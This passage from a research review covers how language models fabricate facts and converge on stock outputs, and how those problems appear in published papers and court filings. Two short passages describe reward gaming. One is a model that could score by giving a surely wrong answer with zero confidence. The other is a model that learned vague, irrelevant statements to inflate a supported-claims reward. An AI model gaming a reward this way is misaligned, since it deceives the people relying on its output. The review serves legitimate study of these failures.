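where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains both by stating its confidence accurately and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could earn the maximum by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

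The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A model trained only for correctness got 63.0% right, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points, the same as if it had claimed complete certainty every time. A model trained with the confidence reward got 62.1% right, with a gap of 3 points.

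On six datasets not used in training, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after training for correctness alone and 40 for the original model. A stated confidence of 90% could still be far too high on an unfamiliar subject. The method also lengthened the average answer from 92 tokens to 249, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but widened the gap on HotpotQA from 3 points to 9.

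Stating confidence removes fabrications only if a person or program withholds the answers that fall below some threshold. Che and colleagues recommend applying the threshold only after training, because a model that must answer every training question can't learn to refuse them all. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this approach raised the share of easy questions that passed the threshold from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

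### Answering from documents

In retrieval, a search program finds passages related to the question, by shared words or embedding similarity, and adds them to the prompt. The model still writes its answer one token at a time, and nothing forces it to copy the passages accurately. Wei and colleagues tested the effect on four question sets, with these average results:

| Model | Right, without documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, without documents | Wrong, with documents |
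|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7% | 38.6% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 37.7% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 31.0% | 44.4% | 20.5% | 18.8% |

The paper concludes that external information consistently improves performance, but the figures for the original Llama model do not fit that conclusion. With documents, the model gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, because it abstained less. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, its wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Documents on the right topic may have made the model more likely to answer even when they lacked the fact it needed.

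Damani and colleagues' experiment supports this possibility. The model trained only for correctness remained almost completely certain even though two thirds of its questions lacked at least one relevant paragraph. In Roig's tests with fictional leases, models also filled in missing terms. A model can also misstate a document that contains the answer, for example by giving last year's figure as this year's. Retrieval works better with abstention training, as the last row of the table shows, but it requires a search and a longer prompt for every answer.

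### Checking the finished text

In claim checking, a model splits a text into separate factual claims, a search finds passages relevant to each one, and another model judges whether the passages support it. A developer can use the results to delete or flag claims, or to train the model that wrote the text.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, applied this check to biographies by Qwen3 8B and found no support in the passages for 76.2% of the claims. Some of those claims may have been true, since the search could have missed the evidence.

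Suppose a biography contains 30 claims, 9 of them true, and a checker removes 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The checker removes about one true claim, and about eight true and two false claims remain, so about a fifth of the remaining claims are still false.

Chen and colleagues gave a model the whole response and some relevant documents, and asked whether the response and the documents contradicted each other. This was two to four times faster than checking every claim separately. They used the result as a reward, with 1 for a response without contradictions and 0 for any other. After training, the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell to 45.8%. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

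A reward based on the percentage of supported claims reduced the unsupported share to 51.7%, but the model learned to write vague statements and irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rates the quality of general answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. Even the all-or-nothing reward led to short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helped to keep the declines small.

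### Following one invented reference

Suppose a user asks whether street trees help people sleep. A model replies that people on tree-lined streets slept 22 minutes longer, citing a 2018 article by Pell and Oduya in the *Journal of Urban Health*. The model fabricated the article, although the journal is real.

Retrieval finds several real articles on trees and health, one of which reports better sleep but gives no figure in minutes. The model might cite that article correctly. It might instead keep citing the invented article, which fits the topic, or attribute the 22-minute figure to the real one. A program that accepts references only to retrieved documents would catch the invented article, but not the invented figure attributed to a real one.

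If the invented reference survives this step, claim checking splits the sentence into parts. The result depends on whether the checker looks for contradictions, as in Chen and colleagues' training, or for support:

| Claim | Looking for contradictions | Looking for support |
|---|---|---|
| Pell and Oduya published this article in 2018 | Passes, because no document denies it | Fails |
| People on tree-lined streets slept longer | Passes | Passes, because of a different article |
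| The difference was 22 minutes | Passes, because no document gives another figure | Fails |

So a check for contradictions would miss the reference, but a check for support would catch it unless the first step had dropped it and kept only "people on tree-lined streets sleep longer".

A real but obscure article would also fail the check for support if the search missed it. Looking up the title and authors in a library catalogue would distinguish it from a fabricated one, and tools that check citations in submitted papers can work this way. But a catalogue entry shows only that an article exists, so someone or something still has to read the article to check the figure of 22 minutes.

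### Detecting errors from inside the model

Semantic entropy needs several answers and misses errors that are repeated across them. Some detectors need only one answer. The simplest averages the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. Damani and colleagues compared this with the stated confidence of their specially trained model and with a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

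| Method | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Probe trained on HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Token probabilities ranked answers fairly well on HotpotQA but were much too high, because the model usually reached an answer during its reasoning and then repeated it with probability close to 1.

The detector proposed by Liew and colleagues, which adds small random changes to the model's representation of the question, did better on general errors. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3 8B, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On questions for which five sampled answers all had similar meanings, its advantage over the best other method ranged from large (0.78 against 0.66 on one dataset) to negligible (0.766 against 0.761 on another).

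With an AUC of 0.81, the detector still misses many errors. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of right answers catches only about 48% of wrong ones. Liew and colleagues also warn that their method may flag rare but true facts, which can depend on a few memorised examples, as repeated errors can. The method requires extra computation for every answer and works best when the answer is a name or another specific entity.

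A detector could trigger an abstention or a search. Tong and colleagues recommend choosing the detector by the type of error. Measures of uncertainty suit answers that change between attempts, while outside evidence is more useful when the model has learned something false.

### Does abstention make a model less useful?

Users usually want an answer, so a model that often abstains may seem less helpful. The next table compares models before and after training that encourages abstention. The first row instead compares a model trained this way with one trained only for correct answers. The last column is the penalty per wrong answer at which the two versions would score equally, if a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. Some percentages are calculated from the published ones.

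| Trial | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama with documents | 52% → 44% | 48% → 19% | 0% → 37% | 0.27 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen without documents | 23% → 19% | 61% → 13% | 16% → 69% | 0.08 |
| Chen and colleagues, short factual questions | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% | 0.05 |
| Chen and colleagues, graduate-level science | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 1% → 28% | 0.21 |

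The objection is correct if only right answers count, because the model that abstains more gives fewer of them in every row. But that model would score higher in every row if each wrong answer lowered the score by even 0.3 points. A wrong answer may do almost no harm to someone who can easily check it, but it could harm a patient checking a dose far more than a right answer would help.

Training a model to abstain need not reduce its factual knowledge. When Chen and colleagues required their trained model to answer every short factual question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Its average score on ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 to 62.2. None of the trials measured how people react to a model that declines to answer more than half of their questions.

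### Have benchmarks changed their scoring?

Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience and the stricter Harvey legal benchmark, penalise wrong answers, as OpenAI proposed. Che and colleagues cite results in which at least 33 leading models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience. The best models now score well above zero, but the questions have changed and newer models know more, so the improvement doesn't show that the penalty led developers to train models to abstain.

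However, OpenAI wanted the established benchmarks to change, and there is no clear evidence that any of the ten it reviewed had adopted stated penalties by October 2026. Researchers can add their own option to abstain, as Chen and colleagues did for the graduate-level science questions, but this would not change the published rankings that developers compete on. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience also sets a confidence threshold of only 50%, which is too low for medical or legal advice.

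## Experiments in restoring variety

The remedies for convergence that take the fewest resources change how a program samples tokens or how a user words a request. Others call the model several times for each answer, and retraining the model takes the most resources. A remedy can work by one measure and fail by another, because a model may express the same idea in different words or replace one overused answer with another.

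### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature moves probability from favourites to alternatives. Suppose a model chose its metaphor for time with a single token, and had the shares found earlier for single metaphors, with 85% for the river and about 5% or less for each alternative. At temperature 2, the river's share would fall to 55%, and the effective number of metaphors would rise from 1.9 to 3.7. The higher temperature would also affect every other token in the answer, including those where only one choice makes sense.

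Min-p is a decoding method that tries to make high temperatures usable. At each token, the program does the following:

1. It finds the probability of the most likely token.
2. It multiplies this by a fixed setting, such as 0.1.
3. It drops every token whose probability is below the result.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token.

The method sets a higher cut-off when the model is more confident in its top token. If that token has a probability of 0.95, the cut-off is 0.095 and no other token survives. If it has a probability of only 0.05, every token above 0.005 is kept.

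Min-p can only remove options, so any added variety must come from the higher temperature it permits. In the metaphor example, the cut-off at temperature 1 is 0.085, and min-p leaves only rivers. At temperature 2, the cut-off drops to 0.055, and all the alternatives remain.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p sampling, reported better quality and diversity than top-p sampling, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found that min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The original human evaluation left out a third of the scores and used faulty statistical tests. Where an AI judge produced two scores, the original paper reported the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p. The min-p researchers then ran a second human evaluation with a different task, and Schaeffer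 found no advantage for min-p in those data either.

The dispute matters because Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, found that most answers were still very similar, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler, which may not add variety at all, is weak evidence about other remedies. They also point out that the Hivemind study did not test any changes to training. Both objections are sound, but they leave open whether a remedy that doesn't change training would be enough.

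A program can also use a high temperature only for the part of the task that needs it. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a two-stage method in which the model writes a plan at temperature 1.2, then turns it into a full answer in a separate call at the default temperature. This varies the plans while keeping the sentences as orderly as usual.

### Rewording the request

In their September 2026 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]". One added the word "creative", another asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and a third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The last asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times for each of 12 topics.

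The researchers applied three measures of variety to the answers' embeddings, calculating each within single models, between the models' average answers, and for all answers pooled. Each rewording scored higher than the plain request in about 80% to 92% of these comparisons. The poet prompt worked best. It raised the effective number of directions in which the answers differed from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers. It also produced the shortest answers, so extra length does not explain the gain.

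The rewordings did less to separate models from each other. Four of the five reduced one measure of difference, the average dissimilarity between models' typical answers, by 3% to 12%. The other two measures increased modestly.

More varied embeddings don't guarantee more ideas, so an AI reader labelled the main idea in samples of 100 answers for the plain request, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual choice. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% with the plain request to 34% with the poet prompt and 35% with the prompt to avoid the usual choice. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 and 3.97 respectively, but this increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

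These counts may understate the gain in variety, because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers could contain many new ideas or just be hard to classify, and the labels don't show which. The experiment shows that rewording makes the favourite metaphor less common, but it is unclear how many real alternatives replace it, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

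### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks the model for a list of answers instead of one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. A program then draws one joke at random in proportion to the stated probabilities. The method can help because a model that always gives its most typical response will now give a typical list, which still contains several jokes.

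For the metaphors about time, a model might list a river at 0.40, a thief at 0.25, a weaver at 0.15, a candle at 0.12 and a tide at 0.08 (invented numbers). A program drawing from this list would return a river 40% of the time instead of 85%, and the effective number of comparisons would be 4.3. Leaving the draw to a program is safer because models asked to choose evenly tend to repeat one option. However, if the model writes the same list on every request, users will only ever see those five comparisons.

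Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. But direct prompting is easy to beat because it asks for only one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used a harder comparison, a prompt that asks for all the answers at once. The table gives coverage, the percentage of a simple question's valid answers that the model listed after 20 or 100 attempts. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's message.

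| Prompt | Llama 8B, 20 answers | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 20 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 66.7 | 92.4 | 67.2 | 92.8 |
| All answers, with probabilities | 66.7 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| System prompt, no probabilities | 55.3 | 83.0 | 54.8 | 76.3 |
| System prompt, with probabilities (the original method) | 60.3 | 89.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |

The original method did worse than asking for all the answers. Adding probabilities in the system prompt helped by 1 to 6 points, but adding them in the user's message made little difference to Llama and lowered GPT-4o's coverage by about 5 points. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for a list. But the test measured how many short answers a model could list, not the variety of single poems or stories, so it does not directly contradict the original results.

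### Banning favourite names

Writers can tell a model not to use names it overuses, such as Elara and Elias. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested whether the model then overuses another one. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given items in a fixed order.

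Their main measure is the chance that two characters, drawn at random from all the stories by one model under one method, have the same name:

Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a particular name, and N is the number of named characters. Another check counted how many English names appeared in US government records of real first names.

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | English names found in records |
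|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Second agent that rejects overused names | 1.0% | 38% |
| Verbalized sampling of names | 0.8% | 43% |
| Verbalized sampling with a record of names already used | 0.4% | 44% |

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change could be due to chance.

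The ban produced new favourites. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had retrained to avoid overused phrases chose Fitzwilliam 51 times. The old favourites' contribution to the match rate fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while that of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The total still fell by more than three quarters, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the ban merely displaces the repetition.

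A ban can also backfire. Llama 3.3 70B normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. When given a list of forbidden names, it began naming characters and repeatedly used Zorvath (78 times) and Zephyrine (73 times), which raised its match rate from 2.8% to 8.1%. The ban generally led models to use more made-up names. In German, the share of names that appeared in a register of real names dropped from 43% to 9%.

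In the more successful method, the model writes the story with placeholders such as "[CHAR_1]" and then lists five sets of names with probabilities. Drawing one set at random removed 89% of the repetition. But the method doesn't track names across stories, so an overused name can still recur, though less often. In one run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara stayed the most common name throughout, at 9% to 12% of characters.

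The researchers therefore added a record of names. A name's score is its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or its share in the current run, whichever is higher. The program chooses the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%, or the set with the lowest total score if none qualifies. This brought the overall reduction to 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens.

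Part of the advantage comes from surnames. About 40% of the names chosen this way had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories, and Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. When the researchers counted only first names, the match rate was 1.00%, hardly better than the 1.08% for the second agent. Three readers, including the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced the names. A majority had a preference in eight pairs, and in six of those they judged the new names more natural. With so few pairs, the result could be due to chance.

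Using new names did not make the plots more varied. Whichever naming method the researchers used, the stories were more alike without required items, and average embedding similarity rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Supplying the items as pictures rather than words reduced name repetition in four of five model families, so giving a model unusual material may increase variety more than telling it what to avoid.

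### Changing what the model prefers

People who have a model's parameters can change its preferences directly. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, which post-training alters. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces a run of these layers with the corresponding ones from the base model, without full retraining. In three model families, this gave the most varied answers of the methods tested on questions with many correct answers, and most answers remained correct. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers instead worked less well. The advantage persisted when all the models used verbalized sampling.

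Diversity-aware preference training changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method called DivPO, which builds each pair in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a request, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers above a quality threshold form one group, and those below it form another.
3. From the good group, the program picks the most unusual answer as the preferred one.
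4. From the poor group, it picks the most ordinary answer as the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, or if another language model picks it as the most different.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a model writes five metaphors about time. Three use rivers and score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, one uses a candle and scores 0.80, and one is garbled and scores 0.20. Pairing the best answer with the worst would train the model to prefer the 0.95 river metaphor to the garbled one. DivPO would instead train it to prefer the candle metaphor to the 0.40 river metaphor. This removes one cause of convergence by ignoring small differences in score above the threshold, which reward training otherwise turns into large gaps in probability.

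A developer can instead add variety to the reward. Let the bonus for an answer y be −γ × log π(y), which is larger for answers that the model rarely gives. With the same KL penalty as before, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β + γ)) × exp(R(y)/(β + γ))

The bonus evens out the reference model's probabilities and weakens the effect of the reward. If raters favour familiar text by α × log π₀(y), the exponent on π₀ becomes (α + β)/(β + γ), which equals 1 when γ = α. A bonus as strong as the raters' preference for familiar text would therefore restore the reference model's proportions among equally good answers.

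The bonus also makes bad answers more likely. If one answer scores 0.2 below another, training with β at 0.05 and no bonus divides its odds relative to the other by about 55. With γ at 0.1, training divides them by only 3.8. A quality threshold like the one in DivPO limits this side effect if the reward model gives bad answers low scores. If it scores fabricated details as highly as real ones, rare fabrications may pass the threshold and earn the bonus.

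Some newer methods try to let users request variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model for quality and diversity together by adding special tokens to the prompt, each linked to a different way of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied samples on demand and then continues with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It reports that the model's attempts stayed varied during reinforcement learning, but lost their variety when the model started from ordinary training on example answers. Variety also matters for learning, because if every attempt at a problem repeats one solution and earns the same reward, the training has nothing to reinforce.

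### Matching people's answers

More varied answers do not always match people's answers more closely. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026), Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give each answer as often as people do. One dataset contained 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions. On one question, 53.8% of Americans surveyed called education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority and 3.9% opposed it. Training rewarded the model for giving the four options probabilities that matched these percentages.

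Jo compared this with adjusting the temperature. The distances below are zero when the model's probabilities match people's exactly.

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Training, on questions not used in training | 0.13 |

Choosing a temperature for each question requires knowing people's answers beforehand, so it isn't a practical alternative. Changing the temperature also can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order. Training can correct the ranking, and it worked nearly as well on questions the model had not seen.

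The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people for short answers. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The effective number of these answers is about 2.5, so even a model that matched people perfectly would be fairly repetitive on this question. On about 30% of questions, none of the model's answers before training matched any human answer. After training, this happened on about 20% of new questions.

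The training also had side effects. The *Family Feud* version cut off about a third of its short stories and told more stories about a girl in a village than the original model did. Its jokes had more varied set-ups but usually lacked a punchline. Training can therefore make a model more like people on one task and more repetitive on another. Jo tested only one very small model, and a larger one might handle the training better.

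### Does variety cost accuracy?

Sampling at a higher temperature can make false answers more or less common, depending on which answer the model already favours. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and four wrong answers 5% each. At temperature 2, the right answer falls to 50%. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 80% and the right answer 20%, the same change raises the right answer to 33%. Higher temperatures therefore do most harm when the right answer is already the most likely, which is a good reason to keep them for open-ended requests.

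Few experiments measure variety and accuracy together, and most of those count all wrong answers, not fabrications specifically. Restoring a base model's layers added variety while keeping most answers correct, and Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy. Jo's two datasets had opposite effects on a general knowledge test. Training on survey questions made the model spread its probability more widely and get fewer questions right, while training on *Family Feud* made it more confident and more accurate. Added uncertainty would not be expected to help on questions with one right answer.

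*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reports hallucination rates up to 25.6% lower, and 14.6% lower on average, in a model with half a billion parameters. The method adds several parallel components to the model and trains them to represent text differently, so that their errors are less likely to coincide. It does not make the model's answers more varied, so the result does not show that varied answers reduce fabrication.

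Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on the reverse question, whether reducing fabrication also reduces variety, in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* They applied three known remedies for hallucination to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On programming problems, they measured the share of a solution's techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely sequences of two to four words were repeated.

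| Remedy | How it works | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to check it, then revises it | Up 2% to 4% for two models and up to 12.5% for the smallest; mixed for Mistral 7B | Up about 2% to 8% |
| DoLa | The program subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from the final layer's | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% | Down about 2% to 8% |
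| Retrieval | A search adds relevant documents to the prompt | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

Reducing fabrication therefore doesn't always affect variety in the same way. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions lead the model to consider other solutions, and that DoLa suppresses early layers that matter for creativity. In a separate test, activity in the early layers was the better predictor of unusual solutions, which fits their explanation for DoLa. However, most of the changes were small, and the study measured unusual techniques and repeated phrases, not whether separate answers share an idea. It also relied on earlier work for the claim that the three methods reduce hallucination.

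None of these three methods trains the model to abstain, and abstention makes variety harder to measure. In the earlier example of five invented authors, training the model to abstain nine times out of ten lowers the effective number of answers from 3.9 to 1.6. By that measure the model has lost more than half its variety, but the only change is that it gives false names less often. A fair test would therefore measure errors on factual questions and variety on open-ended requests, using the same model before and after training. Jo's comparison of test scores and stories comes closest to this, but Jo assessed the stories only informally.

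## Fabrication and sameness in published text

A model's answer usually passes through an author, and often an editor, before it is published. They may delete an invented reference or reword a stock phrase, so the rates of fabrication and sameness in laboratory tests don't carry over to journals, newspapers or court filings. Researchers can search published text for both, but they rarely know which texts a model helped to write.

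### Invented references in research papers

Of all fabrications, false references are the easiest to check, because a cited article either exists or doesn't. Two large counts of them were published in May 2026, with very different totals.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. The check had three stages:

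1. A program looked up each title in two scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a title if the search found the work itself or several papers that cited it.

Some real references still fail such a check because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any individual reference as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, and they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to December,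 the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, checked individual references in PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to February 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes their method. The team looked up the identifier attached to each reference, such as a DOI, and flagged the reference if the identifier's record did not match it and none of four databases contained the cited title. They then used software and manual checks to remove false alarms. Of 97.1 million references, they classed 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks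 of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references appeared in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Zhao's rate per reference checked is roughly 30 times the rate that Topaz's figures imply for 2025.

The identifiers probably explain much of this gap. An article that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so Topaz's team could find an invented reference only if it carried another article's identifier or a made-up one. The team left out about 28 million references that had no identifier. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were actually invented, but not how many invented references it missed. The team's count is therefore close to a minimum.

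Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be wrong in either direction. It would be too high if real references became harder to match after 2022, for example because new papers were indexed more slowly. A rise of just 0.1 percentage points in ordinary matching failures would account for over a third of the excess in PubMed Central. The estimate could also be too low, because the third stage accepts a title that several papers cite, so the method could miss invented articles that models suggest repeatedly. The researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

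Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Devdiscourse's *Fake citations surged 12-fold since 2023* (2026) reports the same turning point in Topaz's audit.

Studies that check references by hand are smaller, but they avoid the baseline problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences on language technology. A program flagged 2,950 papers that cited titles it could not find, and the researchers then searched for those works themselves. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 a year later.

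None of these studies observed anyone using a model. Topaz's team names paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Sakai and colleagues note that an author may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. The best evidence that models are involved comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation was 0.44. Given this evidence and the timing of the rise, models are likely its main cause, though they don't explain every case.

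### Whom invented references credit

Zhao and colleagues also looked at the author names in unmatched arXiv references. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher, so models often make up the author along with the title. When a name did match, it tended to belong to someone prominent. The matched researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in real references from the same month and field. About 91% of them had male names, compared with 84% in real references.

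The invented references therefore tend to name well-known researchers, as one would expect if models fill the author field with names that often appear near the topic in training text. But some of the gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues matched names to researchers. When several researchers shared a name, the matching relied on how close each one's work was to the citing paper, and a researcher with hundreds of publications is more likely to have written something close.

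The invented teams were less realistic than the individual names. They were smaller than real teams and kept less closely to the custom in many fields of listing the senior researcher last.

Real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models recommended many of those too. If so, the effect on scientific credit would extend well beyond fabrications. But papers with invented references often come from newcomers, who may cite famous names without a model's help. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

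### Can journals catch them?

Most invented references get through the existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their journal versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained after review and editing. One reason is that affected papers usually contain few invented references, so a reviewer who looks up three references out of 40 will probably miss the only false one.

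Several free tools now look up every reference automatically. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on three documents containing 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones, including some that were invented and some with wrong identifiers.

| Tool | Problematic references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
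| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At these rates, RefChecker would flag about 20 references in a list of 40 sound ones, and HalluCiteChecker about 11. Three documents are too few for precise rates, but an editor clearly couldn't reject a paper on such a result alone. Similarly, Denny and colleagues found that of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's data.

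Several flagged references in a paper are stronger evidence of fabrication than one. In the ACL study, 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a reference confirmed to be fabricated, compared with 77% of those with four or more. According to Badalova and Mayr, the ACL's final checks in 2026 found citations of nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

Even a perfect tool of this kind would miss a citation to a real article that doesn't contain the claimed result, such as the 22 minutes of extra sleep in the earlier example.

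### Invented authorities in court

Lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases their opponents cite, and a judge can demand to know how a false citation came about. Court rulings therefore give details that reference counts can't. A good example is *Fletcher v. Experian* (US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026), decided on 18 February.

Robert Fletcher sued the credit agency Experian and a lender over identity theft, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) explains. While his law firm was fighting sanctions for a poorly researched complaint, one of its lawyers filed a reply brief. The court identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact in it, according to HR Daily Advisor's *5th Circuit Throws Down on Use of AI*, and ordered her to explain why it should not punish her.

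Legal Newsline reports that the lawyer first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose and the false citations came from publicly available sources. The judges concluded that AI had drafted a substantial part, if not all, of the brief, that she had not checked the result, and that she had not been forthcoming with them. They ordered her to pay $2,500. Legal Newsline adds that she might have avoided the penalty by being candid. The court saw no need for special rules on AI because it could already discipline lawyers for inaccurate filings.

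Other courts have dealt with similar filings. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. Their brief also attributed quotations to some other sources that did not contain them. In *LNU v. Blanche*, two immigration lawyers defended invented cases and quotations as typing errors, and the Ninth Circuit suspended them, according to the law firm Steptoe.

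A court may sanction a lawyer for fabricated material without establishing who or what produced it. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) describes a lawyer sanctioned over memoranda with fabricated citations and nonexistent quotations. The judge said only that she strongly suspected the use of an AI tool, and pointed to a lawyer's duty to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), the lawyer facing sanctions had never used generative AI himself, but he admitted that he had not fully checked the memorandum he submitted.

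Rulings also reveal only the cases that someone noticed. Nobody knows how many filings contain false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. A rising number of rulings could mean that lawyers are submitting more false citations, that courts are checking more carefully, or both.

### Does writing become more uniform?

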